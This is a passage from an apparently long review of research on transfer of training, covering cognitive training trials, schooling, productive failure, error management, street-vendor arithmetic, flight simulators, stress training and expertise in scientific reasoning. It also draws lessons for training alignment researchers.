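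Barnett and Ceci's objection to any single effect size for far transfer also applies here. The similarity of results across programmes partly answers it, because results ought to vary if some kinds of far transfer were common and others rare. But the experiments cover only a small part of what Barnett and Ceci had in mind. Nearly all used standard mental or school tests, and Sala and colleagues analysed only scores from immediately after training, because so few experiments had followed people for longer. The average is good evidence that a few weeks of such training don't raise test scores in general, but it provides little evidence about effects on someone's work several years later.

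### The ACTIVE trial and dementia

The ACTIVE trial (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly) has followed people for two decades. It recruited 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over in 1998 and 1999 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each had up to ten sessions of one type of training, in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, and the fourth had none. In speed training, people had to find and identify things on a computer screen as the display got more complex and they had less time to look at it. Some of the trained people also had booster sessions about one and three years later.

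For most of its history, ACTIVE looked like evidence against far transfer. People improved at what they practised, and the speed and reasoning groups were still ahead in those abilities ten years later. But Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019) wrote in *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training* that this kind of training usually improves neither untrained abilities nor everyday functioning. Gross and Rebok are ACTIVE researchers. The trial's best-known practical result is on driving, but *Evidence for Narrow Transfer after Short-Term Cognitive Training in Older Adults* reports no overall benefit, because people with speed or reasoning training caused fewer collisions over six years but were in more collisions that were not their fault.

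In the latest follow-up, *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026) used health insurance records to find out which of 2,021 participants had been diagnosed with dementia by the end of 2019. In the untrained group, 49 per cent had been, compared with 40 per cent of those who had speed training and were assigned to boosters. After adjustment for differences such as age and health, the rate of diagnosis was 25 per cent lower in the speed-training group assigned to boosters than in the untrained group (confidence interval 5 to 41 per cent). Speed training without boosters made no difference.

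This was the only one of the six combinations of training and boosters to show a reliable benefit in the adjusted analysis. Coe and colleagues also compared each whole training group with the untrained group, as the original random assignment allows, and found no statistically significant differences. For speed training, the estimated reduction was 13 per cent, but the data were also compatible with a small increase. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*, the statistician Baptiste Leurent pointed out that looking at several subgroups makes a chance finding more likely.

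Leurent also thought the comparison unfair, because only people who had completed at least eight of the ten training sessions could have boosters, whereas the untrained group included everyone, however ill or unmotivated. The people who dropped out do seem to have been at higher risk. Of the 47 who started speed training but missed too many sessions, 55 per cent later received a diagnosis. A fairer comparison includes only people who qualified for boosters. Those randomly assigned to have them had a 19 per cent lower rate of diagnosis than those assigned not to, but the confidence interval extended to no difference.

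If the result holds up, it would be remarkable for a task on a screen to have affected people's health many years later, but it still wouldn't show that speed training improves reasoning or the ability to learn new things. The records contain diagnoses, not test scores, and a person might be diagnosed later because they kept driving and saw more of their friends. Training that slows decline in old age also needn't raise the ability of a healthy 25-year-old. The groups that practised memory and reasoning, which are closer to what a researcher needs, showed no reliable reduction in diagnoses.

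### Schooling

Schooling is the main apparent exception. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants. Intelligent children tend to stay at school longer, so a simple correlation would not show that schooling raises intelligence. They therefore included only studies that tried to separate the effect of schooling from this tendency. Some adjusted for scores on an intelligence test taken before people's schooling diverged. Others studied the effect of raising the school-leaving age, or compared children of almost the same age who fell on either side of the cutoff for starting school.

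Each extra year of education raised intelligence-test scores by about 3.4 points on average, with estimates ranging from 1 to 5 points depending on the method. The tests have a standard deviation of 15, so the average gain was roughly 0.2 standard deviations per year of education, and studies found signs of it even in old age. A few weeks of computer training has not reliably produced a gain that large.

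A higher score on an intelligence test doesn't necessarily mean greater general ability. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests have in common general ability. If schooling raised general ability, scores should rise on all the tests, with the largest gains on the tests that reflect it best, whereas if schooling taught only particular skills, scores should rise only on tests that use them.

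Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary compared these possibilities in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* (2015). They used data on 1,091 people in Scotland who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and ten different tests at about 70. After adjusting for the score at 11, they found that the best explanation was a direct link between education and some of the tests, with no effect on general ability. The study doesn't settle the question, because it covered one group of people, all born in 1936, whose schooling was not randomly assigned. But Thorndike would have expected the result, because schools teach vocabulary, arithmetic and ways of approaching a written problem, and intelligence tests use all of these.

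### What the null results cover

Sala and Gobet recommended that schools and professional courses concentrate on material from a particular discipline rather than on general principles such as all-purpose problem-solving skills. The advice to concentrate on a discipline follows from their evidence, but the advice against general principles goes beyond it, because the experiments tested whether practice enlarges a general capacity. People who practised dual n-back learned no principle they could apply to the intelligence test. Children in the chess and music lessons did learn principles, but mostly about chess and music, and the researchers tested them on other things.

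The average of zero for working-memory training is no reason to doubt the results of Fong and colleagues, because they taught people a statistical rule and tested them on problems it fits. It also doesn't refute Taatgen's theory, under which adults would gain little from rehearsing steps they already know.

The same distinction applies to alignment exercises. This literature suggests that spending a month on difficult puzzles about small neural networks won't make a trainee a sharper thinker in general. The trainee might still learn from the puzzles how a transformer stores information, or that disabling a component is a good way to test an explanation. The experiments on capacity training didn't test this kind of knowledge or methods.

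## Preparing people to learn the next problem faster

Thorndike and Woodworth didn't test whether training helps people learn a second task faster, though they allowed that it might. Someone who had practised on rectangles might start out no better at triangles than a beginner but still learn them faster. Many later experiments, including those with the fortress story, didn't test for faster learning either.

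In *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), Bransford and Schwartz blamed this gap for much of the pessimism about transfer. They compared the usual transfer test to sequestering a jury to keep it from outside information. Test-takers can't look anything up, ask a colleague, or try an idea and revise it when it fails, but employers expect new recruits to learn from manuals, software and colleagues. Bransford and Schwartz proposed measuring transfer as preparation for future learning. The experimenter gives people resources or feedback on the target task, then measures how quickly or how well they learn it.

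Suppose one group of trainees has done some exercises and another has not, and both average 2 out of 10 on their first test with an unfamiliar software tool. After an hour with the manual, the group that did the exercises averages 8 and the other group averages 5. An experimenter who stopped after the first test would conclude that the exercises had no effect.

Experiments on text editors already allowed for learning, because nobody expects people to use a new editor without learning it. According to Bransford and Schwartz, Singley and Anderson found much more evidence of transfer on the second day with a new editor than on the first. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (Schwartz, Bransford and Sears, 2005) adds that earlier experience often makes people worse at a new skill at first, but better after several attempts.

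### Plans for saving eagles

Kay Burgess asked fifth-graders and college students to write a plan for increasing the number of bald eagles in their state. None of them had studied the subject, and neither group produced a workable plan. The college students wrote better sentences, but none of them mentioned, for example, that baby eagles may imprint on the humans who feed them.

Burgess then asked both groups what they would want to find out. The fifth-graders wanted to know how big eagles are and what they eat. The college students asked what kind of ecosystem supports eagles and what had threatened them. Bransford and Schwartz take this as a sign that the college students' education had prepared them to learn about eagles, though not to write a plan unaided.

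That may be true, but Burgess didn't have time to let anyone do the research and see who learned more. The college students were also older and had been admitted to college, so they might have asked better questions no matter what they had studied.

### A lesson inside the test

In a 1998 experiment on teaching theories of memory, Schwartz and Bransford controlled what students did before a lecture. One group looked for patterns in simplified data from classic experiments. Another group read a chapter about the same experiments and summarised it. Both groups then heard the same lecture. A third group analysed the data twice and heard no lecture.

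All the students then predicted the results of a new memory experiment. Among those who had heard the lecture, students who had analysed the data did much better than those who had summarised the chapter. Students who had analysed the data twice instead of hearing the lecture did very poorly, so the analysis seems to have helped only those who then got an explanation. Testing everyone before the lecture would have given the wrong impression, because the summarisers did better on factual questions, such as whether people tend to remember the first thing they read.

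This experiment had no group that summarised the chapter but missed the lecture, so it couldn't show how much the lecture had added for each kind of student. Daniel Schwartz and Taylor Martin (2004) made that comparison possible in a study of ninth-graders learning statistics. Their design is called double transfer because students have to use what they gained from an earlier activity to learn from a new resource, and then apply what they learned from the resource to a later problem.

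The pupils had to compare exceptional results measured on different scales, such as records in two athletic events. Statisticians do this with a standardised score:

Standardised score = (result − average) / standard deviation

A jump 20 centimetres above average scores 2 if the standard deviation is 10 centimetres. In another event, a jump 60 centimetres above average scores only 1.5 if the standard deviation is 40. The first jump is therefore the more exceptional. The experiment went as follows:

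1. Some pupils tried to invent their own way of comparing such results. Others learned a procedure and practised it.
2. All the pupils later took a test. For half of each group, it included a worked example showing how to calculate a standardised score.
3. Later in the test, everyone tried a new problem that called for a standardised score.

The two groups did equally well on the new problem without the worked example, but the pupils who had tried to invent a method did better with it.

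To measure this kind of transfer, you compare how much the resource helped each group. Suppose that 30 per cent of each group solve the problem without the example, and that 60 per cent of the inventors and 35 per cent of the others solve it with the example. The example raises the success rate by 30 percentage points for the inventors and 5 for the others, so inventing has added 25 points to the example's benefit.

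This answers the complaint that preparation for future learning is just an easier test. Both groups had access to the same example, so an easier test alone would have raised both scores. But pupils who had already learned one procedure may have seen little reason to study another. If so, inventing may have left pupils with an unanswered question rather than made them better at learning.

### Attempting a problem before the lesson

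Some teachers use this effect by asking students to attempt a problem before explaining how to solve it. In one lesson Bransford and Schwartz describe, students see two sets of numbers, {2, 4, 6, 8, 10} and {4, 5, 6, 7, 8}. Both average 6, and the students have to invent a single number that captures how the sets differ. Many choose the range, which is 8 for the first set and 4 for the second. The teacher then shows them {2, 2, 10, 10}, which also has a range of 8, although all its numbers are far from the average.

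The students revise their formulas and try them on further sets. They may then see the standard deviation, which is about 2.8 for {2, 4, 6, 8, 10} and 4 for {2, 2, 10, 10}. Early results suggested that students who had invented faulty formulas judged the strengths and weaknesses of other unusual formulas better than students who had learned the standard formula directly, who simply called the unusual ones wrong.

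Manu Kapur developed a version of this method called productive failure. Students, often in groups, try several solutions that usually fail, and the teacher then uses these attempts to explain the correct one. In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Kapur combined 53 studies that compared attempting problems first with getting instruction first. Students who attempted problems first did better on tests of understanding and transfer, by an average of *g* = 0.36 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), and carried out procedures about as well as the others (−0.03). Nearly three-quarters of the comparisons were in mathematics and physics, and most of the students were in sixth to tenth grade or at university.

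Instruction first, however, had a small advantage for children in second to fifth grade and for general skills such as designing a fair experiment. One explanation is that failure is useful only if learners can tell they have failed. A child trying to make a ball roll as far as possible may be pleased with a trial that changed two things at once. An alignment trainee could make the same mistake by counting a model's improved behavior as a success without having found out what caused the change.

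The evidence has some weaknesses. In about half of the comparisons, the groups differed in more than the order of teaching; they might have had different teachers, for instance. Studies that followed Kapur's design more closely found larger effects, but most of those studies were less controlled, so it's hard to tell how much the design itself helped. One correction for publication bias raised the estimate to 0.87, but it uses only statistically significant results, so 0.36 is the safer figure.

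Studying a worked solution may also prepare people better than inventing one. It generally did in research summarised by TIE, a publication for international schools. People who failed to invent a suitable solution learned less, perhaps because they stuck to their first ideas.

Independent replications of productive failure would help. A public atlas of replications lists only one of Kapur's *Productive failure in mathematical problem solving* (2009), which succeeded but was run by Kapur himself. Well-known findings about teaching sometimes fail to replicate. *What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025) repeated a 1978 experiment on adjusting a tutor's help to a child's progress, and found no effect on how well children solved problems alone afterwards. There is also little evidence yet from programming, which is closer to what alignment trainees do. A 2025 paper on teaching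 beginners Python, discussed in the blog post *Productive failure*, refers to the method's "infancy" in computing education.

### Encouraging errors

Error management training applies a similar idea to adults learning practical skills. A trainer gives people basic information about a piece of software, then sets them difficult tasks without telling them how to do them. The trainer encourages them to see mistakes as useful, with slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!", but doesn't help when something goes wrong. The usual alternative is a tutorial with step-by-step instructions that prevent mistakes.

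*Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. None of the studies had an untrained group, so the average effects compare error management training with other kinds of training.

| Studies included | Average advantage (*d*) |
|---|---|
| All 24 studies | 0.44 |
| Performance measured during training | No reliable difference |
| Performance measured after training | 0.56 |
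| Test tasks similar to the training tasks | 0.20 |
| Test tasks that required a new solution | 0.80 |
| Compared with exploring without encouragement to make errors | 0.19 |

People who follow instructions can do well on similar tasks, but the instructions help less when the procedure has to change. People who have made mistakes have had to work out what went wrong and try something else. An earlier experiment by Keith and Frese suggests that they also learn to control their frustration and to plan and check their work.

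The 0.80 comes from comparing different studies, and those with more novel tests may have differed in other ways. When a study included tasks of different difficulty, Keith and Frese used only the hardest, where they expected error management training to help most. Eighteen of the studies taught new software, three taught database searching and three used decision-making tasks on a computer. Most participants were university students, though six studies recruited employees.

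Trainees can learn from an error only if they notice it. A word processor immediately shows what a command has done, whereas a statistics program may produce output that a beginner can't interpret. Keith and Frese expected error management training to help only when the task gave clear feedback. The average advantage was 0.56 with clear feedback and not reliably different from zero without it. But the difference between these two sets of studies could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.08), and Keith and Frese declined to conclude that clear feedback was necessary.

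Still, in one study of database searching, people given step-by-step training did about three-quarters of a standard deviation better. It's hard to tell from a list of search results whether you searched well. Alignment exercises with an answer key give clear feedback, but a researcher working on an unsolved problem may never find out about a mistake.

When mistakes are harmful or hard to notice, trainees may be able to learn from other people's. In a 2006 study, some firefighters read accounts of fires in which the person in charge had made errors, and others read success stories. Those who read about errors identified more of the problems in new scenarios.

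### Efficiency, innovation and adaptive expertise

Schwartz and colleagues distinguish two dimensions of transfer: efficiency, which is using a known solution quickly and accurately, and innovation, which is using what you know to construct a solution to an unfamiliar problem. A course can build one while neglecting the other. For example, a 1997 study by Sander and Richard found that teaching people how a word processor is organised helped them learn other word processors faster. But teaching the organisation usually takes longer than teaching the commands alone, so it looks inefficient if you test people only on the program you taught.

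The Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki used the term "adaptive experts" for people who combine efficiency and innovation. Adaptive experts do familiar work well and can change their methods when the work changes, while routine experts are good only at familiar work. A study of bookmakers in Brazil found a similar difference. They all handled ordinary bets in much the same way, but those with more schooling were better at devising methods for unusual ones. This was only a correlation, so people who were already more flexible may have stayed in school longer.

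Adaptive experts also need to recognise when their knowledge doesn't fit. When school principals tried Burgess's eagle problem, most suggested methods that might work for other animals, such as bringing in adults from elsewhere. These plans were as unworkable as the students', and on the first test the analogies behind them would count as negative transfer. But the principals doubted their analogies, so the analogies did little to stop them learning, unlike the method that Luchins's participants kept using on the water jars. When asked how they would learn to solve the problem, the principals began looking things up and thought about which people to ask and how to win support from the community.

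### Whether this is far transfer

In the controlled experiments, the source and target tasks were closely related. Pupils who tried to invent a statistical method learned more from an example of statistics, and students who analysed data about memory learned more from a lecture about memory. Even the novel tasks in error management studies generally used the kind of software people had just learned. These results mostly show near transfer, although some of that transfer would not have been detected by a test that didn't include a resource to learn from.

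A loose version of the measure could make almost any past learning count as transfer. For instance, people usually relearn a forgotten language faster than beginners learn it. Schwartz and colleagues describe this as one way earlier learning supports new learning, but it isn't far transfer, because the language is the same. To find far transfer, an experimenter would have to give trained and untrained people the same resources in a different subject, then show that the trained people learned more.

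Some of the experiments on general mental ability come close to testing whether training speeds up later learning, though they were designed for other purposes. The pupils in the English chess trial had a year of mathematics lessons between the chess and the test, and those who practised working-memory tasks for two years were at school throughout. If the training had made them much faster learners, the first group should have ended up ahead in mathematics and the second in general knowledge, but neither did. School tests are a crude measure of how fast people learn, but these results don't support the idea that hard practice speeds up learning in general.

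Even for a closely related problem, preparation may help only if people then have something to learn from. The students who analysed the memory data twice were as well prepared for the lecture as those who heard it, but they did very poorly without it. A researcher on an unsolved alignment problem can read related papers, talk to colleagues and run experiments, but nobody can explain the answer to them.

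## From practice settings to work with real consequences

Most of the experiments described so far changed the problem and kept the setting much the same. At work, people often have to use a familiar skill in another place, months after learning it, with colleagues watching and something to lose. In Barnett and Ceci's terms, the context changes while the content stays the same, which might seem to make transfer easier.

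### Market arithmetic and school arithmetic

Many children who sell food in Indian markets also go to school. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tested whether arithmetic learned in one place helps in the other. In Kolkata, they sent undercover buyers to 201 of these children. A buyer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees, then pay the 37 rupees with a 200-rupee note. The buyers chose unusual quantities so that children couldn't answer from memory.

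Each child handled three purchases, and at least 95 per cent got each one right by the second try, mostly in their heads. But only 32 per cent could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number on a standard school test, although most had stayed at school long enough to learn how.

The researchers repeated the study in Delhi with 400 working children and compared them with 200 schoolchildren of the same age, almost none of whom had ever handled a sale. The schoolchildren sold plastic goods for toy money in a pretend market. The last two rows of the table come from a later study, also in Delhi.

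| Task | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Selling two goods, in a real or pretend market | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Working out imaginary sales, with pen and paper | 76% | 96% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Spoken subtraction and division, with no story | 45% | 59% |
| A story about shopping, without pen and paper | 36% | 1% |

In the shopping story, a boy has 200 rupees to spend. Peas cost 100 rupees a kilogram and tomatoes cost 90, and he buys 450 grams of peas and 200 grams of tomatoes. The children had to work out how much money he had left (137 rupees).

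Many working children used shortcuts, such as calculating 11 × 43 as 10 × 43 plus 43. Schoolchildren relied on written methods, and some worked out 24 × 8 by writing down 24 eight times and adding. Banerjee and colleagues think working children resort to half-learned school procedures when a problem looks like schoolwork, while schoolchildren know only procedures that are too slow for a shop.

Nerves and lack of effort don't seem to explain the results. Encouraging the working children, or starting with market problems, seemed to make them less stressed but didn't improve their subtraction. Rewards for correct answers made no detectable difference to either group.

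Still, the paper's title is too strong. The schoolchildren solved nearly all the imaginary sales when they had paper and plenty of time, so they could apply school arithmetic to shopping. They had more trouble in the pretend market. In the later study, when the researchers took away the paper and set a time limit, only 10 per cent gave the right change.

How much difficulty the working children had with school arithmetic also depends on which problems are compared. When researchers asked them addition and multiplication questions aloud, using the same numbers with and without a concrete story, they got 72 per cent right with the story and 64 per cent without it. That gap is far smaller than the one between selling onions and doing long division, so much of the larger gap probably comes from differences in the operations and methods. Children were not randomly assigned to work in markets,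 so the two groups also differed in other ways. The schoolchildren, for example, were on average a grade ahead.

### Whether knowledge belongs to a situation

A 1980s study of five young street vendors in Brazil found a similar pattern. Such findings support situated learning, a theory associated with the anthropologist Jean Lave, which holds that knowledge is tied to the situation in which people acquire and use it. James Greeno and colleagues compared knowing to motion, because an object moves only relative to something else. On this view, school is just another setting, and people should learn a trade's mathematics by working alongside those who practise it.

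John Anderson, Lynne Reder and Herbert Simon replied in *Situated Learning and Education* (1996) that how closely learning is tied to its setting depends on what people learn and how they learn it. They pointed out that the studies of street vendors showed at most that market skills might not carry over to school, not that school arithmetic was useless for giving change. The Indian study also tested transfer from school to market, and the result depends on whether the shopkeeper has time to write.

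The National Academies' chapter on training, *Transfer*, also rejects the strong version of the theory. People learn to read and write at school and use both everywhere. Some work, such as copiloting an aircraft, is too dangerous for a complete beginner. The theory doesn't explain how someone who has only learned to be an apprentice becomes a master.

Learning from one concrete setting can also make knowledge narrower. Singley and Anderson taught students to use a table to solve algebra problems about mixtures. Some students had tables with labels for particular things, such as pennies and nickels, while others had tables labeled "part 1" and "part 2". The students with concrete labels did better on further problems about coins but worse on problems about other mixtures.

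A change of place alone has a moderate effect on memory. A 1989 meta-analysis of more than 50 studies found that people generally remember material better in the surroundings where they learned it. The advantage was smaller when the test included strong reminders of the material. People can also partly make up for being in a new room by imagining the old one.

### What an hour in a simulator is worth

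Pilots can't safely learn everything in the air, so aviation researchers have had to measure how much practice on the ground carries over. They often use the transfer effectiveness ratio, which Yoon (2019) credits to Stanley Roscoe:

Transfer effectiveness ratio = (*C* − *E*) / *S*

*C* is the number of hours of real training people need without the simulator, *E* is the number they need after using it, and *S* is the number of hours they spend in it. Suppose students need 10 hours in an aircraft if they don't use a simulator, and 7 if they first spend 5 hours in the simulator. The ratio is (10 − 7) / 5, or 0.6, so each simulator hour replaces 36 minutes of flying on average.

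Now suppose another 5 hours in the simulator would reduce the flying time from 7 hours to 6. The overall ratio would fall to 4/10, or 0.4, and the ratio for the extra hours would be only 0.2. The first hours might teach students where the instruments are and what order to do things in. Later hours increasingly repeat what students already know, and some parts of flying can't be learned on the ground. If students always need at least 5 hours in the air, the simulator can't save more than 5, however long they spend in it.

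Povenmire and Roscoe measured this decline in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer* (1972). They randomly assigned beginners at the University of Illinois to spend 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground trainer while learning to fly a light aircraft. The table gives the results for students who passed their final flight check.

| Trainer hours | Students who passed | Average flight hours | Flight hours saved | Overall ratio | Ratio for the added hours |
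|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 45.4 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 13 | 40.3 | 5.2 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 9 | 38.6 | 6.8 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 10 | 37.9 | 7.5 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first three hours in the trainer were worth more than the same time in the air. An hour in the trainer cost $16 including the instructor, and an hour in the aircraft cost $22, so another hour in the trainer was worth paying for only if it saved at least 0.73 (16/22) of a flight hour. Povenmire and Roscoe estimated that students reached this break-even point between the fourth and fifth hours. With a cheaper simulator, it pays to continue for longer. Yoon reports that military simulators cost, on average, 5.9 per cent as much per hour as the aircraft, so an hour of practice needs to save only about four minutes of flying.

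The groups in this experiment were small, and leaving out the students who failed could have distorted the averages. When Povenmire and Roscoe instead estimated when each student's scores reached the passing standard, the savings were similar, but students varied so much that the differences could have been due to chance.

The same trainer also seemed to work better in 1969, when 11 hours in it saved 11 hours of flying. By 1972 the trainers were often faulty and the instructors had lost some of their enthusiasm. The difference in results could be chance too, but a ratio measured in one course may not apply to another course with the same equipment.

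### How realistic practice has to be

People can learn a procedure by practising on something that looks very little like the real equipment. In a 1965 study, soldiers learned a 92-step procedure for operating a control panel. Some practised on the real equipment, which cost $11,000, some on a $1,000 simulator, and others on cardboard mock-ups and photographs. The groups took equally long to learn the procedure and performed it equally well later.

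Motion cues in flight simulators have sometimes improved training and sometimes not. In *Transfer of Training from a Full Flight Simulator* (2018), six pilots qualified to fly a twin-engine turboprop after training only in a simulator with no motion platform. This suggests that pilots can train successfully without one, but the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether a platform would have helped.

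The results in medicine are similar. Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012) reviewed 24 studies comparing realistic simulators with simpler ones for learning to listen to the heart and lungs, perform surgical techniques or manage emergencies such as cardiac arrest. Both kinds were consistently better than no training, but they differed from each other by only 1 to 2 per cent on average, and nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for realism. *Simulation-based education in urology* points out that too much realistic detail may even distract and overload beginners.

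*Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training* recommends focusing less on how closely a simulator resembles the real setting and more on whether it works the same way for the task. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* gives the example of a raw chicken breast, which doctors use to practise guiding a needle into a blood vessel with ultrasound. It responds to ultrasound in much the same way as a patient, though it doesn't look or feel like one.

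Trainees also have to practise the relevant action. Medical students who stitched simulated tissue on a device that signalled their mistakes did better than students who only heard lectures or watched a film about stitching.

Practising one part of a task at a time can help. In a 1980 study, some pilots learned a dive-bombing manoeuvre in four segments, starting with the last and adding the earlier ones. They tended to learn faster than pilots who always practised the whole manoeuvre, and then performed it better. Practising parts separately is less effective when people have to do several things at once and each affects the others. Alignment exercises often separate analysing results from choosing experiments, although in research each depends on the other.

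### Whether people use their training at work

Employees who can do what a course taught them may still not do it at work. *Transfer of Training* (Blume, Ford and colleagues, 2010) combined 89 studies of what predicts whether they will. Transfer increased with cognitive ability, conscientiousness and motivation to learn. It was also greater where the workplace, and especially supervisors, supported the use of new skills.

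These are correlations, and some of them are inflated. Many studies asked trainees to rate both the support they received and how much they used their training. Someone who likes their job may give high ratings to both, even if support has no effect on what they do. Blume and colleagues found that correlations with transfer were consistently stronger when the same person supplied both measures, or when both were collected on the same occasion. An alignment programme would have this problem if it asked its graduates how motivated they had been and how useful they found the training.

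In *Workplace Climate and Peer Support as Determinants of Training Transfer*, Martin (2010) had supervisors rate trainees' skills before and after a company course, rather than relying on trainees' own reports. Trainees improved more if they worked in a division with a better climate or had more support from their peers. But the divisions may have differed in other ways, and the supervisors who rated the trainees also help create the climate.

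Colleagues can also discourage people from using what they have learned. A 1991 report on the Los Angeles police noted that new officers were commonly told to forget everything they had learned at the academy. Similarly, a trainee who has learned to test every explanation thoroughly might join a team that rewards quick results.

### Performing under pressure

High stakes can make people worse at things they know how to do. In a 2005 experiment by Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr, students did mental arithmetic, first without added pressure and then with money at stake, a partner depending on them and a camera recording them. Students with a large working memory did best on the hardest problems at first, but they lost this advantage under pressure. One explanation is that worry takes up working memory they would otherwise use for the calculation.

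Stress training is meant to prevent this. In a common method, people learn the task, then learn to cope with a source of stress, and then practise the task under stress. In one review, performance under stress improved significantly in 67 per cent of 37 studies of this method.

People who practise under one kind of stress might learn to cope only with that kind. In *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001) had people perform a laboratory task under stress before and after training for that task and that source of stress, then changed either the source of stress or the task. The training still helped in both cases. This is encouraging for people who can't predict what pressure they will face, though laboratory stress is mild compared with responsibility for other people's safety.

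*Stress Training Improves Performance During a Stressful Flight* (McClernon, McCauley and colleagues, 2011) tested the method in a real aircraft with 30 people who had never flown. All of them first learned some basic manoeuvres in a simulator. Half then kept a foot in ice-cold water while they were told to cope with stress by breathing normally, concentrating on the task and paying close attention to the flight targets. They then practised in the simulator with a foot still in the water. The others had the same amount of simulator practice without the water or the advice.

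After a break of about ten minutes, an instructor spent about ten more minutes flying each person to a practice area. The person then flew the light aircraft for 15 minutes, able to see only the main instrument display. Those who had done the stress training flew more smoothly, and instructors who didn't know which training they'd had rated them higher. They reported feeling as stressed as the others, so they had apparently learned to fly better despite the stress.

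The experiment can't show whether the cold water was necessary. The advice alone may have been enough, since it reminded people to watch the targets they were about to fly to. The experiment also tested people almost immediately, so it's unclear how long the benefit would last.

Training may also suit some people better than others. LaFollette and colleagues trained some players under stress in the sunflower-and-zombie game. When the rules switched, the change in players' performance was related to their physical stress reactions and to traits such as how well they tolerate uncertainty.

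### A known standard of correct performance

In most of these studies, someone could define good performance. The change from 200 rupees is either right or wrong, and the pilots in the cold-water experiment had to hold their heading within five degrees. With a standard like this, trainers can decide what to practise and when a student is ready. They can also calculate a transfer effectiveness ratio, which depends on knowing when people have reached the standard.

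Much research has no such standard. If nobody can check decisions about whether a frontier model has a hidden goal, nobody can say how many hours it takes to become competent at making them. A training programme could ask senior researchers to rate its graduates, but the raters may not know the right answer either.

Even when there is a standard, learners can become dependent on constant feedback. In experiments on movement skills, people who heard their result after every attempt did better during practice than people who got a summary every 15 attempts, but worse in the long run. Learners who get frequent feedback may not have to detect their own errors. An alignment trainee who checks the answer key after every step gets little practice at detecting errors, and will need that skill when there is no answer key.

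## What carries over between research problems

Scientists regularly move to unsolved problems, and psychologists have studied what carries over. Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, gave the same research problem to four specialists, six researchers from other areas and 30 undergraduates. The specialists were psychologists who had done much of their research on memory. The other researchers were social and developmental psychologists who had equally long publication records but had published almost nothing on memory. The undergraduates came from a range of subjects, and none had taken a course in psychological research methods.

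### Designing experiments outside a specialty

Participants had to explain the spacing effect, which is that people remember material better when they spread their study over time, and they had two theories to test. According to the first, memories become linked to the surroundings and mood in which a person studies. These change over time, so spaced study creates more links, and one of them is more likely to match the conditions when the person is tested. According to the second, the mind treats the gaps between encounters with the material as a sign of how long it will need the memory, and forgets more slowly when the gaps are long.

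Each person had about 40 minutes to design experiments on a computer, which generated the results from a mathematical model of memory. They could vary six things, including the gap between study sessions, the delay before the test and the kind of test. They predicted each result before seeing it and thought aloud throughout. The table divides the students at the middle of their range of scores on a mathematics admission test.

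| | Memory specialists | Other psychologists | Students with higher maths scores | Students with lower maths scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the theories when designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Broke rules of thumb for choosing values, on average | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Judged a theory by opinion alone | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |
| Drew correct conclusions about single variables | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |
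| Ran an experiment that was far too easy or too hard | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |

Both groups of psychologists designed experiments to test the theories, related the results to those theories, and supported their conclusions with evidence. They chose values far enough apart to show an effect, predicted simple patterns, and rarely mistook noise for a finding. They were better than the students at seeing when the effect of one variable depended on another. The students could interpret the effect of a single variable nearly as well as the psychologists, but many changed variables without regard to the theories.

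Only the specialists reliably showed three other skills. They varied the kind of memory test because they knew that many effects appear on some tests and not others. They chose delays in the same range as the gaps between study sessions, where one of the theories makes an important prediction. They also avoided experiments in which people would remember almost everything or almost nothing, although only one of the six other psychologists made that mistake.

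The specialists also made more progress on the problem. All four rejected the first theory, which was false in the computer's model, and far fewer of the other participants did. The specialists ran fewer experiments than the other psychologists (2.8 on average, compared with 4.8) but made them more complex. The other psychologists kept theirs simple, which is sensible for someone who doesn't know the field.

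Schunn and Anderson review two earlier studies that also found that general skill is not enough. In 1993 Jan Maarten Schraagen asked people to design a study of what drinkers taste in Coca-Cola. Psychologists from other areas were as systematic as specialists in taste and the other senses, but their designs, though logical, were unlikely to work in practice. In 1983 James Voss and colleagues asked people how they would raise crop production in the Soviet Union. Political scientists who specialised in other regions spent a long time working out what the problem was, as specialists on the Soviet Union did. Chemists did no better than undergraduates. The chemists may have lacked the skill, or known too little about Soviet farming to use it.

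To predict which skills would be shared, Schunn and Anderson wrote each one as a production rule. If a rule required no facts about memory, they expected all the psychologists to have it. The predictions did well, but the classification is partly a matter of choice, because they concede in a note that the same skill can be written either as a rule for one field or as a general rule that uses a fact about that field.

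The groups were also tiny, with four people in one and six in the other, and Schunn and Anderson used a much looser statistical threshold than usual for marking differences as notable (*p* < 0.2). That was reasonable for comparing the two groups of psychologists, since a strict threshold would have made it too easy to find no differences. Still, samples this small can't establish that two groups are equally skilled.

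The comparison doesn't show where the shared skills came from either. The psychologists may have learned them through research, or people who already thought this way may have been more likely to become professors. Students with higher maths scores on an admission test did only slightly better overall than the rest, which makes general ability a less likely explanation, but the test doesn't measure interest in evidence. Social and memory psychologists also often work in the same department and analyse data in similar ways, so transfer between their fields is nearer than transfer from chemistry to politics. The task supplied the question and both theories, so it didn't test judgement about what to study.

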